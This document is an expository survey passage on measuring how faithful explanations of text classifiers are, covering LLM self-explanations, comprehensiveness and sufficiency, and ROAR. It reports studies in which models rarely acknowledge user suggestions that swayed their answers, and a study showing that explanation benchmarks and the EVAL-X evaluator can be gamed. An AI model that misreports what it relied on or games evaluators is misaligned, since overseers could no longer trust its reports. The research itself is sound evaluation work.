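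In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, an updated version of a 2024 paper, Brandl and Eberle tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral). The models had to recognise the sentiment of film-review sentences, find signs of forced labour in news articles, and check climate claims against statements from Wikipedia. When a model answered correctly, the researchers compared the tokens it selected with those marked by people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

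| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 21 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |

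Agreement was highest on the shortest texts, but length alone can't explain the differences. The climate texts were much shorter than the news articles, yet agreement on them was among the lowest. Results also varied widely within the news articles. Evidence of overtime or violence often includes obvious words such as "hours" or "harassment", while abuse of vulnerability is harder to identify. People also found the climate task difficult. The average kappa between pairs of human annotators was only 0.36, which limits how much agreement to expect from a model.

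For the sentiment and forced-labour tasks, Brandl and Eberle also masked tokens step by step and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared self-explanations and human rationales with two attribution methods, gradient times input and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Masking the first 5% to 10% of tokens generally reduced this preference most when the tokens came from self-explanations.

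This result favours self-explanations more than it should. A list of selected words has no order, so the researchers sorted it by repeatedly choosing the words whose removal caused the largest fall. They sorted human rationales the same way but used the attribution methods' own rankings, so the sorting optimised self-explanations and human rationales for the test itself. When the researchers masked the self-explanations in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The comparison between self-explanations and human rationales is fairer because both were sorted the same way, and the self-explanations did at least as well.

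The attribution methods had another disadvantage. They scored the entire prompt and often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of the text. In the news articles, they also gave high scores to publishers' names, dates and links. These scores may be partly faithful, because the models need formatting tokens to process a prompt. But the scores don't help a reader who wants to know which part of the article suggests forced labour. A benchmark could rank only the tokens of the article, though this would hide any real influence from the rest of the prompt.

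### Training models to report what they relied on

Training might make self-explanations more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each text. They trained two versions of Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name that word. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, the topic of news items and the logical relationship between two sentences.

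An explanation passed the test if replacing the named word with a placeholder changed the model's prediction. After training on explanations, the share that passed on tweets rose from 12.0% to 30.0% for the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% for the larger one. The share rose in five of the six combinations of model and task, and fell only for the smaller model on news topics, from 24.8% to 19.9%. Training on correct labels instead of explanations had little effect on the share for tweets, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gains there.

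One word rarely decides a prediction, which limits how high these scores can go. In a sample of tweets from the training data, removing the word that leave-one-out had identified changed the prediction only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. The trained models' scores of 25% to 30% are fairly close to these limits. When the models could list any number of words, 45.1% and 43.5% of their explanations passed, compared with 21.6% and 23.4% before training. However, this score also depends on how many words a model lists, because removing more words makes a change more likely.

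In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues worked with larger units. They gave models short questions together with a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggested answer or a retrieved passage. The model had to answer and then state whether it had relied on that information. To check, the researchers removed the information and generated four new answers. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the information as influential if at most one new answer repeated it, and as not influential if at least three did.

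The score for each model's statements is the average of its accuracy on influential cases and its accuracy on non-influential cases, so guessing gets 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

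The researchers' training method, CREDIT, trains a model on its own responses after correcting only the final statement about what it relied on. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. A rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion already scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. On a harder test that includes only answers matching the suggestion, this rule does no better than chance, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77.

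Where the model learns to acknowledge an influence also matters. After training to do so in its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 for the reasoning but only 0.50 for the final answer, which is the part the user reads.

The skill only partly transfers to new kinds of information. After training on four kinds, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on question metadata, which was not among them, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score for recognising the influence of tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53.

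Both training methods also inherit leave-one-out's difficulty with redundant evidence. If two words or passages each provide enough support for an answer, the training labels mark both as unimportant, and a model that learned the labels perfectly would leave out evidence it had used.

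## Top-k faithfulness: deleting or keeping the highest-ranked text

A top-k test deletes the k units of text that an explanation ranks highest, or keeps only those units, and measures how the classifier's score changes. Leave-one-out instead tests each unit separately. A top-k test can compare any methods that rank or select text from the same input, but the result depends on the value of k, which class's score the researchers track, and whether the units are tokens or sentences.

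### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, set out the two measures that most later studies use. If f(x) is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text x, and r is the selected text, then:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the classifier needed the selected text. A low sufficiency score means the selected text alone is nearly enough for the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the text is not sufficient. Terms also vary between papers. For example, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for comprehensiveness. Either measure can be negative, which means the classifier became more confident after losing part of the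 text.

Suppose a classifier gives the example review these probabilities of being negative:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Without S2 ("The plot makes no sense and drags for two hours.") | 0.60 |
| Without S4 ("Avoid it.") | 0.70 |
| Without S2 and S4 | 0.15 |
| S2 alone | 0.88 |

An explanation ranks S2 first and S4 second. At k = 1, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. At k = 2, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

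At k = 1, S2 alone is almost enough for the full prediction, yet deleting it removes only a third of the score because S4 also indicates that the review is negative. Deleting S2 lowers the score by 0.30 and deleting S4 lowers it by 0.20, but deleting both lowers it by 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the sum of the separate drops. Once S4 is gone, deleting S2 lowers the score by 0.55 instead of 0.30.

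In a more extreme case from *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier labelled the sentence "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" as positive, and removing any one word left its confidence at 1.0. At k = 1, every ranking of these words therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, so the test doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The problem is likely to be worse in long documents, where more words can support the same label. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) deletes several words at once for this reason.

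A very large k has the opposite problem. If a test deletes nearly the whole text, it deletes nearly the same words for every explanation, so all explanations get nearly the same score.

### Several cut-offs instead of one

DeYoung and colleagues suggest two ways to choose k for token scores. The first is to set k to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset. This takes little computation, but it applies one length to every text. The second is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

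Averaging over k gives a higher score to a method that puts the units in the right order. In the example, ranking S2 before S4 gives comprehensiveness scores of 0.30 at k = 1 and 0.75 at k = 2, which average 0.525. Ranking S4 first gives 0.20 and 0.75, which average 0.475. A test at k = 2 alone would score the two explanations equally.

The number of words a percentage covers also depends on the length of the text. The top 1% is about eight tokens in a film review of 774 tokens, the average length in *ERASER*. In the 22-word example review, 1% and 5% both come to roughly one word or less, so the smallest cut-offs add little information.

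DeYoung and colleagues used these averages to compare LIME, simple gradients and attention weights. The table shows the results for three of the datasets, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second. The classifier combined BERT with an LSTM.

| Source of the token scores | Film reviews | Fact-checking (FEVER) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
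| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both measures on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of articles about medical trials, where the classifier itself performed poorly. On the fact-checking data, attention was barely better than random scores on comprehensiveness and no better on sufficiency.

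LIME may have an advantage here because it chooses its token scores to predict the classifier's output on texts with words missing, and the test measures that output on other such texts. Gradients describe how the output responds to very small changes in a token, rather than to its deletion. The altered texts may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which would make the drops in score harder to interpret.

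### Counting changed labels

Some researchers count changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability. Comprehensiveness is then the share of texts whose label changes when the selected text is deleted, and sufficiency is the share whose label changes when only the selected text remains. These measures work even if the classifier returns only a label.

The disadvantage is that most changes in the score don't change the label. With two classes, the example review stays negative when either S2 (0.60) or S4 (0.70) is removed alone, so the count is zero at k = 1. The review becomes positive only when both sentences are removed (0.15).

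*Enjoy the Salience* (2021) avoids choosing a fixed k by measuring how much text must be deleted before the label changes, as Zafar and colleagues did. To save computation, it checks the label only after each additional 5% of the text is deleted.

Label counts can also train a model that selects sentences. The reward in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) is:

Reward = labels kept with the selected sentences − labels kept with the other sentences − |share selected − λ|

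Here λ is the target share of sentences to select. In the example review, selecting only S2 gains one point because S2 alone keeps the label "negative", but loses one because the other three sentences also keep it. Selecting S2 and S4 avoids that loss, since the remaining sentences score only 0.15. Without the last term, a model could do well by selecting nearly the whole text.

### The predicted class or the true class

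The choice between the predicted class and the true class changes what the test measures only when the classifier is wrong, because otherwise the two are the same.

A classifier labeled the negative review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive, with a probability of 0.82. If deleting "handsome" lowers that probability to 0.40, an explanation that ranks "handsome" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.42 for the predicted class. The probability of the true class, negative, rises from 0.18 to 0.60, so the comprehensiveness for that class is −0.42. A test on the true class would therefore give the explanation a bad score even though it correctly identifies the word that caused the error.

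The predicted class is therefore the right choice for explaining what the classifier did, and DeYoung and colleagues use it. The true class is useful for finding the words that stopped the classifier from reaching the correct answer. With only two classes, these are the same words that supported the wrong class. With three or more, deleting the words that support a wrong class may just move the classifier to another wrong class.

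Several early studies tested both kinds of evidence. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) scores words by their relevance to the true class. The researchers deleted the most relevant words first from correctly classified documents to measure how fast accuracy fell, and the least relevant words first from wrongly classified documents to measure how fast accuracy rose. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) extended this to three experiments that separate the true class from the predicted one.

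The test on wrongly classified texts depends on the signs of the scores. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) compares Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which gives words positive or negative scores, with a method based on squared gradients, which can't be negative. Deleting the words with the lowest scores corrected more errors than random deletion with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, but fewer with squared gradients. A low squared gradient marks a word with almost no influence, not one that counts against the true class.

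### Why sentences can seem to win

Comparing tokens and sentences at the same k is unfair because a sentence contains many tokens. Suppose in the example that a sentence method ranks S2 first and a token method ranks "avoid" and "it" first. Deleting S2 lowers the score by 0.30, while deleting the top two tokens removes S4 and lowers the score by 0.20. The sentence method seems better, but the token method was allowed to delete only two tokens.

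But the sentence method deleted ten words and the token method only two. Suppose the token method also deletes ten words, and the eight extra words all come from S2. Most of both complaints are now gone, and the probability of "negative" drops by 0.65 to 0.25. That drop is more than twice the sentence method's.

The classifier and the two explanations are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal comes entirely from the amount of text deleted.

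DeYoung and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their own results. On film reviews, Lei and colleagues' selector, which can choose any words, reached an F1 of 0.914, while a model that could select only whole sentences reached 0.860. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the difference may come from how much text each model could select rather than how well it chose.

### Equal budgets and curves

The simplest solution is to give every method the same number of words. This is easy for tokens, but sentences have fixed lengths. A budget of two words is too small for S2, and a budget of ten is too small to add S4 after S2. A researcher has to decide whether to stop before the limit, go over it or cut a sentence short. The table shows how much the score falls if the sentence method stops before the limit.

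| Word budget | Token method | Sentence method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At 12 words, both methods delete exactly S2 and S4, so they tie. Depending on the budget, a test at a single budget could show a large lead for tokens or no difference. A curve over many budgets shows both results, and its average gives one number for the whole range.

Even with equal budgets, token methods have an advantage because they can skip words that have little effect on the classifier, while a sentence method has to use part of its budget on them. Equal budgets are therefore a fair test of how efficiently a method finds influential text, but not of which explanation is more useful to a reader.

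Huang and Chan address a related problem in soft deletion tests, which remove tokens at random with probabilities based on their scores. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being removed in the soft version of comprehensiveness and an 80% chance of staying in the soft version of sufficiency. If one method's scores average 0.5 and another's average 0.2, the first removes or keeps two and a half times as much text, even if both rank the tokens identically.

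Huang and Chan solve this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 average 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, which average about 0.34 and keep the same order. They repeat the test for many values of π and measure the area under the resulting curve. If a method does well on sufficiency when π is small, the few tokens it scores highly contain the necessary evidence.

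### One budget for tokens, pairs and spans

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations whose units differ in size, using two tasks in which a classifier relates two pieces of text. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against evidence.

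The explanations consisted of single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans, where a span is a run of neighbouring tokens. Each pair has one token or span from each text. For "A man playing guitar on stage" and "A man playing banjo on the floor", a token pair could be "guitar" and "banjo", and a span pair could be "on stage" and "on the floor".

One unit therefore contains one token, two tokens or several. Sun and colleagues make the amounts equal with a dynamic threshold, which works in three steps for each text:

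1. Take the top k span pairs and count the different tokens in them.
2. Select the same number of tokens from the top of the single-token ranking.
3. Select token pairs from the top of their ranking until they also cover that number.

If the top three span pairs of a text cover 11 different tokens, the other two explanations also get 11 tokens. A text with longer spans gets a larger token budget. A random baseline uses the average budget over the dataset.

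The researchers replaced the deleted tokens with mask tokens and counted how many predicted labels changed. They built each type of explanation with each of three attribution methods (Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients) and applied them to two language models, BERT and BART. The three methods, two models and two datasets gave 12 comparisons.

Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, token pairs in the other five, and span pairs in none. Sun and colleagues explain that spans often include context that does not directly affect the prediction. The sentence method had the same disadvantage in the ten-word example.

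Span pairs did better on sufficiency, with the best result in seven comparisons, against three for single tokens. A coherent phrase may give the classifier more useful information than scattered words. But on FEVER, which has longer texts, single tokens consistently beat the random baseline, while both kinds of pairs did not do so reliably. The advantage of spans may depend heavily on the shorter SNLI texts. The published formula for sufficiency counts labels that stay the same, so higher scores should be better. The charts treat lower scores as better, and the comparisons make sense only if the charts are right.

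The framework covers three other properties: agreement with human annotations, simulatability and complexity. Simulatability measures how much explanations help a second model predict the first one's labels. Span pairs did best on simulatability in nine of the 12 comparisons, with gains of up to 7.9 F1 points over no explanation. Complexity measures how evenly spread an explanation's scores are, and token pairs did worst on it because their scores stood out least.

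These results are relevant to sentence-level explanations but don't test them directly. An SNLI text is usually a single sentence, so a sentence-level explanation would select all of it. Spans are short enough to leave out most of the surrounding text, while context would probably make up a larger share of the text selected by a full-sentence method.

Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, includes this framework and a follow-up study. The study tested how well token explanations identify the part of a supplied passage that a language model used, and gradient-based methods did poorly. Sun concludes that explanations with high faithfulness scores are not necessarily good at identifying the information behind an answer.

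### A broader comparison of attribution methods

Atanasova and colleagues compared attribution methods across three tasks and three types of classifier. The tasks were to classify the logical relationship between two sentences (e-SNLI), the sentiment of long film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. The classifiers were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words. For each pairing of task and classifier type, they trained five classifiers with different random seeds and averaged the results.

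They tested six methods: Saliency, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through certain parts of the network. They tested each of the three gradient methods with both the L2 norm and the mean, which made nine variants in total.

The study measured five properties:

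- **Agreement with human rationales:** whether the highest scores go to words that people marked as evidence.
- **Confidence indication:** how accurately the token scores predict the classifier's confidence.
- **Faithfulness:** how quickly the classifier's performance falls when the highest-scoring tokens are masked.
- **Rationale consistency:** whether two classifiers that process a text similarly also get similar explanations.
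- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that a classifier processes similarly also get similar explanations.

For the two consistency properties, Atanasova and colleagues compared the networks' internal activations, because two classifiers can reach the same label in different ways.

The faithfulness test masks 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the most important. At each step, it measures the classifier's F1 against the correct labels. The score is the area under the curve of F1 against the percentage of tokens masked, so lower is better. The table shows the results for BERT.

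| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

A gradient method with the L2 norm had the best faithfulness score in all nine combinations of task and classifier. On sentence pairs and tweets, its lead over random masking was large. But on film reviews with BERT, it scored 49.1 and random masking scored 49.3, a negligible difference given that scores varied by about nine points between seeds. The other methods did worse than random masking.

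Redundancy may partly explain this result. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and occlusion tests one token at a time, so most of its scores may have been close to zero. But that would make its ranking nearly random, which doesn't fully explain a result about 20 points worse than random. The test set was also small, with only 199 reviews. In the same table, Shapley value sampling and random masking have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on sentence pairs, which may be a copying error.

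F1 is measured against the correct labels, so if the classifier is wrong and masking the top words corrects its answer, F1 rises and the explanation gets a worse score. This matters most for weak classifiers, such as the LSTM on film reviews, which had an F1 of 0.567.

It also makes scores hard to compare between classifiers. Atanasova and colleagues report that most methods were more faithful for the CNN than for the other two classifiers. But on sentence pairs, the CNN's F1 started at 0.768 and BERT's at 0.892, and a curve that starts lower tends to have less area under it. Comparisons between methods on the same classifier don't have this problem.

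Results on the other properties were more mixed. Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion were generally best at indicating confidence, as one might expect from methods that measure changes in the classifier's output. No method had the best rationale consistency in every setting. On BERT with sentence pairs, for example, LIME had a correlation of 0.52 and Saliency with the L2 norm had 0.30, but on film reviews Saliency had 0.41 and LIME had 0.27. Dataset consistency was low to moderate for all methods.

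When the researchers averaged the scores for all five properties, a gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations and LIME in the other two. Gradient methods also took much less computation. On BERT with sentence pairs, Shapley value sampling took about 330 times as much as Saliency, a gradient method. These results are a good reason to use gradient methods with the L2 norm by default, especially on short texts. The averages are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because they also include properties such as agreement with people.

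The results for LIME differ from those in *ERASER*, where LIME beat gradients on film reviews from the same original collection. The two studies used different classifiers and tests. *ERASER* deletes at most half the text and tracks the probability of the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues mask up to all of it and track performance on the correct labels. The tests could therefore explain the reversal as much as the methods do.

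### The same measures on large language models

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test whether removing attention layers from a language model, which reduces the resources needed to run it, also changes how well LIME and Kernel SHAP explain it. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 attention layers, starting with those that changed their input least.

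The eight datasets covered question answering, sentiment and the logical relationship between texts. For each one, the researchers tested 200 examples, averaged the scores for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The table shows the LIME results (accuracy, comprehensiveness and sufficiency) on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

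| Layers removed | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 / 0.384 / 0.127 | 0.836 / 0.344 / 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.820 / 0.088 / 0.349 | 0.836 / 0.347 / 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.822 / 0.342 / 0.125 | 0.835 / 0.334 / 0.154 |
| 8 | 0.823 / 0.336 / 0.116 | 0.830 / 0.316 / 0.157 |
| 12 | 0.800 / 0.333 / 0.123 | 0.772 / 0.195 / 0.140 |
| 16 | 0.807 / 0.373 / 0.110 | 0.501 / −0.003 / 0.053 |

Across their study, Tropeano and colleagues found that faithfulness scores could change sharply while accuracy stayed stable. Removing one layer from Llama-3 barely changed its accuracy, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088 and sufficiency became much worse. Both scores nearly recovered after removing three more layers. Because the model with four layers removed also lacks that first layer, losing it can't alone explain the drop. Mistral changed more gradually, and its comprehensiveness reached zero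 only when its accuracy fell to chance.

A lower score does not necessarily mean a worse explanation. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's original probability for its answer, so it can reach 0.90 for a model that starts at 0.90 but only 0.60 for one that starts at 0.60. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that removing layers may lower the model's confidence, and with it both scores. Comparing explanation methods on the same model avoids this problem. For comparisons between models, where it remains, Sun describes a normalised version of AOPC that other researchers developed.

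Tropeano and colleagues ranked the tokens of the whole prompt, including the instructions, so deleting the top tokens could lower the model's confidence by making the task unclear, even if all the evidence in the passage is still there.

Two studies can also rank the same explanations differently if one measures comprehensiveness in probabilities and the other in log probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes deletion tests that often use the logarithm of the probability of a fixed response. In logarithms, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 counts as 0.41 and a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 counts as 1.10, although the second fall is a third as large in probability. Logarithms are practical for long responses, whose probabilities are tiny, but they give more weight to texts on which the model was already unsure.

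## How far deletion tests can be trusted

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how a classifier scores incomplete text. But classifiers learn from complete texts, so a fragment such as "The plot makes and for two" is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and its score may mean little. If deleting the top-k words lowers the score, the cause could be the lost evidence or the damage to the text.

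The clearest measurement of this problem comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. A network trained on normal pictures was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures and 0.5% of the time on damaged ones. A network trained from scratch on damaged pictures reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the useful information, and most of the original drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

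### Where the scores on damaged text come from

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for a particular trained classifier, a fall in the score is clearly caused by the change to the text. The important question is why the classifier responds to that change as it does.

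They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's score for a lone mask token, which never appeared in its sentiment training. That score depends largely on BERT's pretraining, the chosen settings and the random seed. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, so these explanations are misleading, as are tests that use the same scores.

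Someone could also exploit this problem to inflate scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal texts. This is possible because a model can tell extracts, leftover text and full texts apart. It could, for example, stay confident on short extracts and become unsure whenever a longer text has gaps. Hsia and colleagues also used a simple method that encodes the label in its choice of text to inflate scores on EVAL-X, an evaluator meant to catch such methods.

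### Training the classifier on incomplete text

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete text as well as full text, so that incomplete text resembles its training data. In their method, Counterfactual Training, each text in a batch appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.

This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of about 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with random tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the explanation scores, shown here in percentage points for SNLI (the relationship between two sentences) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

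| Method | SNLI sufficiency: ordinary / Counterfactual Training | BoolQ comprehensiveness: ordinary / Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 / 27.1 | 52.0 / 36.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 / 32.9 | 16.8 / 12.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 / 31.0 | 29.9 / 15.5 |
| Best of 1,000 random selections | −1.5 / 15.4 | 55.8 / 31.6 |
| Parallel Local Search | −1.7 / 14.2 | 72.8 / 47.8 |

Anchors looks for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when other words change. On SNLI, it scored better than LIME with the ordinary classifier but worse than LIME after Counterfactual Training, so unfamiliar input can affect the ranking of methods as well as their scores. Most scores got worse after this training, which Hase and colleagues explain by noting that words that push the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the remaining text is unfamiliar.

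The main drawback of Counterfactual Training is that it produces a new classifier, so it can't show whether explanations of a classifier already in use are faithful unless the owner is willing to replace that classifier. Some of the training examples are also odd, because five percent of a review can be very little text. In the example review it is one word, so the classifier might have to learn to label "Tuesday" as negative.

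### Ways to remove text

Without special training, the choice of removal method matters more. The effects also differ between tokens and sentences.

| Removal method | Effect on scattered tokens | Effect on a whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Leaves fragments and closes the gaps | Usually leaves normal but shorter text |
| Mask tokens | Keep the text's length and word positions | Leave a row of placeholders that reveals the sentence's length |
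| Attention mask, which stops the model from reading the tokens | Keeps word positions without a placeholder | Resembles deletion, but with a gap in the positions |
| Embeddings of zeros | Insert vectors that match no real word | Insert a row of such vectors |
| Likely words from a language model | Keep the text fluent but may restore the evidence | Require an invented sentence, which may contain a new opinion |
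| Partly blanked embeddings | Weaken each token according to its score | Weaken all the words equally if they share the sentence's score |

Hase and colleagues compared the first five by removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measuring accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets. Attention masks and mask tokens preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask, and BERT's was up to 10.5 points lower with embeddings of zeros than with mask tokens. After Counterfactual Training, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

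Replacing removed words with likely ones keeps the text most natural, but surprisingly, its accuracy was often more than 10 points below the best method's. The comparison was unfair because, according to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*, the other methods used a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while this one used only one removal to limit computation. Replacement words can also mislead a classifier even when the text looks normal, so lower accuracy doesn't always mean the input is less familiar.

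These results are for tokens, and deletion may be a better choice for sentences. Rychener and colleagues found that deleting a sentence changed BERT's vectors much less than deleting the same number of scattered words.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, introduced the last method in the table. If "avoid" has a score of 0.9, soft comprehensiveness sets each number in its embedding to zero with a probability of 0.9. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability. If x′ is the altered text and f(0) is the score for an input of zeros, and f(x) is higher than f(0), the two measures are:

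Soft comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) / (f(x) − f(0))

Soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(x′)) / (f(x) − f(0))

Each measure uses its own x′, and higher values are better for both. Neither requires choosing k, and two explanations with the same top words can get different results if their word scores differ.

However, an explanation that gives every token a score of 1 would do perfectly on both measures without distinguishing between any of the words, because soft comprehensiveness would blank the whole text and soft sufficiency would keep all of it. Huang and Chan's adjustment prevents this by giving all methods the same average score.

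### Removing text and retraining

Another solution is to train a new classifier on the altered texts, as Hooker and colleagues did with the damaged pictures. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top 10% of each example, then the top 30%, and so on.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each altered dataset.
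4. Compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained after random removal.

If accuracy falls faster than with random removal, the attribution has found useful information. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to text by replacing words with mask tokens, and changed it to handle redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a new classifier can still recognise the sentiment. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, trains a new classifier and computes new attributions before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, the new attributions should rank "liked" highest.

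Their summary score is 0% if an attribution does no better than random masking and 100% if masking its top tokens immediately lowers performance as much as masking everything does. The table shows results for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The last dataset, bAbI-3, consists of artificial reasoning problems.

| Dataset | LSTM: gradient / Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient / Integrated Gradients |
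|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1% / 32.5% | 25.4% / 35.1% |
| SST | 7.6% / 37.8% | 26.1% / 32.9% |
| SNLI | 18.7% / −13.9% | 50.7% / 56.7% |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0% / 25.9% | 34.0% / −27.9% |

Integrated Gradients did better on both sentiment datasets and worse on bAbI-3, while on SNLI the ranking depended on the classifier. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar input, but the test no longer measures the original classifier. Suppose a classifier relies only on "Avoid it" in the example review. A faithful explanation would highlight those words, but a classifier retrained without them could learn to use "makes no sense" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful explanation a poor score. Recursive ROAR reduces this problem, but it too tests a type of classifier on a dataset rather than a single trained classifier.

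The masks can also reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues computed attributions for the correct label, so "bad" might be masked in negative reviews but not in positive ones. A new classifier could then learn that a visible "bad" means the review is positive. This can make a faithful method look worse than it is.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a method can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model. In their example, each input has two features, and only the first is related to the label. One method reports whichever feature the model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. Another method reports the first feature whatever the model does. This method gets the better ROAR score because removing the first feature always destroys the information about the label.

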